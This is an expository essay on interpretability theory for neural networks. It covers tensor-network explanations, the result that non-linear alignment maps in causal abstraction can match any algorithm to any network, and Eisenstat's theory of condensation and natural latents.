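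The paper also cites a theorem that deep networks of manageable size can approximate any function made of a manageable number of small pieces, each with only a few inputs. These functions include everything a computer can calculate efficiently. But knowing the pieces may not explain the whole, just as most people could not work out what a computer chip does from a diagram of every logic gate. The theorem also does not show that a trained network uses such a decomposition, or that a researcher could find it.

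The paper has no experiments, but it uses refinement to compare existing methods by how closely the new diagram must follow the original network.

| Method | What has to match the original | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels | There is no internal diagram | Differences between networks that give the same answers in different ways |
| Analysis of attention heads | The diagram is the original architecture | Mechanisms that cross the boundaries between heads or share one head |
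| Transcoders, which replace a component with a more readable one | Each component separately | Patterns spread over several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace influence between features | Only the network as a whole | Which original component does what |
| Networks trained with very few connections | Nothing, because this is a new network | How an existing network works |

Methods with more freedom can find more natural parts, but they make it harder to connect those parts with the original network. The edits to GPT-OSS-20b kept some of that connection because they replaced the model's own vectors and the rest of the model ran as usual.

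### Networks built from tensors

A program that searches for refinements needs a quick way to measure faithfulness and complexity. Gauderis and colleagues suggest tensor networks. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. The matrix that represented the letter "b", for instance, is a two-dimensional tensor. A tensor network writes a large tensor as several smaller ones multiplied together. For example, if every entry in a 10-by-8 table equals a number for its row times a number for its column, 10 + 8 = 18 numbers can replace the 80. Anyone can check such a factorisation from the numbers in the table, without running the network on sample inputs.

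Some of the same researchers build networks with this structure, called χ-nets. According to their project's website, CompInterp (2025), the design lets researchers identify subcircuits from the weights, with mathematical guarantees and without sacrificing performance. The site gives no measurements to support these claims. In 2025 the developers were still extending the methods to transformers and to the convolutional networks common in image recognition.

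If the claims are correct, engineers could build networks that are easier to analyze as a composition of parts. Building them would not explain an ordinary language model, which was trained without this structure. To explain such a model this way, someone would first have to show that a tensor network reproduces its internal steps as well as its answers.

### Any algorithm for any network

All these definitions use a map between a network and an explanation to compare them, and a flexible enough map can make almost any comparison succeed. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a model interpretable to a user if translating the model's answer into human terms gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. They acknowledge that any function is interpretable in principle under this definition,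 given a suitable translation and a suitable user.

They therefore restrict the translations. A sound translation must keep each description true of the same objects, so "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one". They also compare the model and the user on a small set of concepts rather than on raw inputs, because even a 10 by 10 image of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one at a time.

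The same problem affects causal abstraction, the theory behind many experiments that edit a network's activations. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables to parts of the network, and tests whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network. In one standard task, a network is given four items and should answer "yes" only if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. For A, A, B, C, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". For D, E, F, F, only the second pair matches. If the researcher copies the activations for "first pair matches" from the second run into the first, neither pair should count as matching, and the answer should change to "yes".

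A variable is usually spread over many units, so researchers first transform the activations with an alignment map, which collects the variable in one place. They swap that part and then reverse the transformation. Most experiments use a linear map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens when the map can be any reversible function. They prove that any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, on five assumptions:

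1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, as texts can.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible answer.
4. The network has enough units and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof works because the map can act as a lookup table. No two inputs produce the same activations, so the map can be used to identify the input and assign it the values that the algorithm would calculate. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the algorithm's answer. In that case the map carries out the algorithm, rather than the network.

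Sutter and colleagues also show that researchers can learn such maps in practice. On the matching task, a linear map worked much less well in a small network's third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the relevant variables are no longer easy to separate there. With a non-linear map, the difference between layers disappeared. The most complex maps succeeded in over 80% of tests on an untrained network with random weights. But no map worked for an algorithm that copied the first item and calculated the answer from it. The researchers suspect their maps were too small, so a map that exists in theory may still be hard to find.

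They then tested language models on sentences like "Maria and Omar found a mango. Omar gave it to", where the next word should be "Maria". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. Yet non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size and, less accurately, to the small trained models. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.

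Despite the perfect scores, a map fitted using some names usually failed when the researchers tested it on others. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples. Testing with new fillers is therefore a good way to detect a map that has memorised its examples. McCoy and colleagues included such a test by leaving out some combinations of filler and role. They also restricted the map to a tensor product followed by a linear transformation, so it could do much less of the network's computation itself.

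Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids the theorem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. In the largest Pythia model, the linear map's success rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy did. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking the assumption is right in this case, though they say they cannot justify this formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned part of the task itself.

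Counting bits offers a compromise, because a more complicated map adds more bits to the explanation. Gauderis and colleagues include these bits in the interpretation cost. But this still requires deciding how many bits to assign to each kind of map. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers never settled the same argument about how complex a probe may be. They also cite work by Maxime Méloux and others showing that many algorithms can match the same network, so counting bits may not identify a single best explanation.

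### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, gives conditions under which two people who organise the same data well must agree. It explains a set of observations using latent variables, quantities that nobody observes directly. Each latent variable is attached to the observations it helps to determine.

The theory scores an organisation by how much information one has to consult to answer questions about any group of observations. In an invented example, the observations are three images, each showing a "b" or a "d". All three letters share a typeface, which either is plain or has serifs, the small strokes at the ends of lines. The two options for each letter and for the typeface are equally likely, so each choice takes one bit, making four bits in total. The table gives the number of bits one has to consult.

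| Organisation | One image | Two images | Three images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each image stored separately | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everything in one block | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One variable for the typeface, one for each letter | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Storing the images separately repeats the typeface. The single block is as short as possible, but one has to read all of it to learn about one image. Only the organisation with a shared variable has the best possible score for every question. *Condensation and relevance* calls this the difference between compression, which mixes information together, and condensation, which sorts it into separate pieces. Someone can then answer a typical question by retrieving only a few pieces. The post notes that people sometimes call such representations "symbolic", though Fodor and Pylyshyn's definition also requires rules that act on the pieces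 according to their structure.

*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* lists the conditions for a perfect score:

- Any single observation is enough to work out every latent variable attached to it.
- Latent variables are related to one another only through more general ones, which are attached to more observations.
- The latent variables attached to an observation are enough to reconstruct it.

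Suppose two organisations of the same data both have perfect scores. Then each variable in one, together with all the more general variables above it, determines the corresponding group in the other. In the example, the variable shared by all three images has to contain exactly the typeface, but the variables for single letters can differ. One person might record "b" or "d", while another records "yes" for a "b" with serifs or a "d" without serifs, and "no" otherwise. Both organisations have perfect scores, and anyone who knows the typeface can translate between them.

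The first condition is hard to meet. Suppose the observations are tosses of a coin that lands on one side three times out of four, and the latent variable is which side it favours. One toss gives little evidence of which side that is. Describing a single toss along with the latent variable takes 1 bit for the favoured side and about 0.81 bits for the result, or 1.81 bits, although the toss itself contains only 1 bit. The method works better for data in well-separated clusters, where a single point usually reveals which cluster it came from.

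*Research directions in condensation* discusses weaker conditions, in which several observations together may reveal a latent variable. If the latent variables are also attached to clearly different sets of observations, the variables in two organisations should still match one to one. Otherwise, each variable in one may correspond to a small group of variables in the other. For example, one person might summarise a random walk of 100 steps by its position at steps 50, 25 and 75, and another by its position at steps 40, 20 and 70. No two of these variables are the same, but each person can estimate the other's from a few of their own.

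The post also describes a difficulty with ordinary scenes. A branch provides some of the evidence about a tree's position, even though the tree's position and the branch's shape seem like separate concepts. The guarantee is clearest when the tree is much larger than the branch. According to the post, the theory needs examples that are more natural than its current ones.

A related theory, described in *Natural Latents* (2025), concerns a single variable that accounts for everything the observations have in common and can be recovered from any one of them. The typeface is such a variable. Two people who each find such a variable for the same observations can translate between their variables, and the theorems allow for small errors in the conditions. The hope in the paper is that similar guarantees can be found between human concepts and those of AI systems. *A summary of condensation and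 its relation to natural latents* shows that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of the agreement in condensation.

Eisenstat's theorem and the one by Sutter and colleagues are compatible. Condensation describes good ways to organise data, but a network doesn't have to use one. A network that stored all four bits about the letters in a single block could still answer every question correctly. To apply condensation to a trained network, a researcher would have to find latent variables in its activations and measure their score.

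Condensation also does not measure how hard it is to translate between two organisations. The amount of information in a variable stays the same under any reversible code, so the typeface and a scrambled version of it count as the same concept under the theory. Sutter and colleagues could match an algorithm to an untrained network because they allowed unrestricted translation of this kind. Two systems that agree in Eisenstat's sense therefore hold the same information, but reading it may require a very complicated map.

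The result also depends on what counts as an observation. If the observations were single pixels instead of whole letters, none would reveal the typeface, and the organisation that scored perfectly would no longer have a perfect score.

The same choices affect how a researcher would explain a language model's understanding of a purchase. One algorithm could represent the purchase as two acts of giving with shared participants, and another could represent it as a single list of buyer, seller, goods and money. Both correctly identify who owns the sofa, so under the assumptions of Sutter and colleagues, unrestricted maps could match either one to the model. To compare them fairly, a researcher would have to choose the permitted maps in advance, fit both algorithms on some people and goods, and test them on others.
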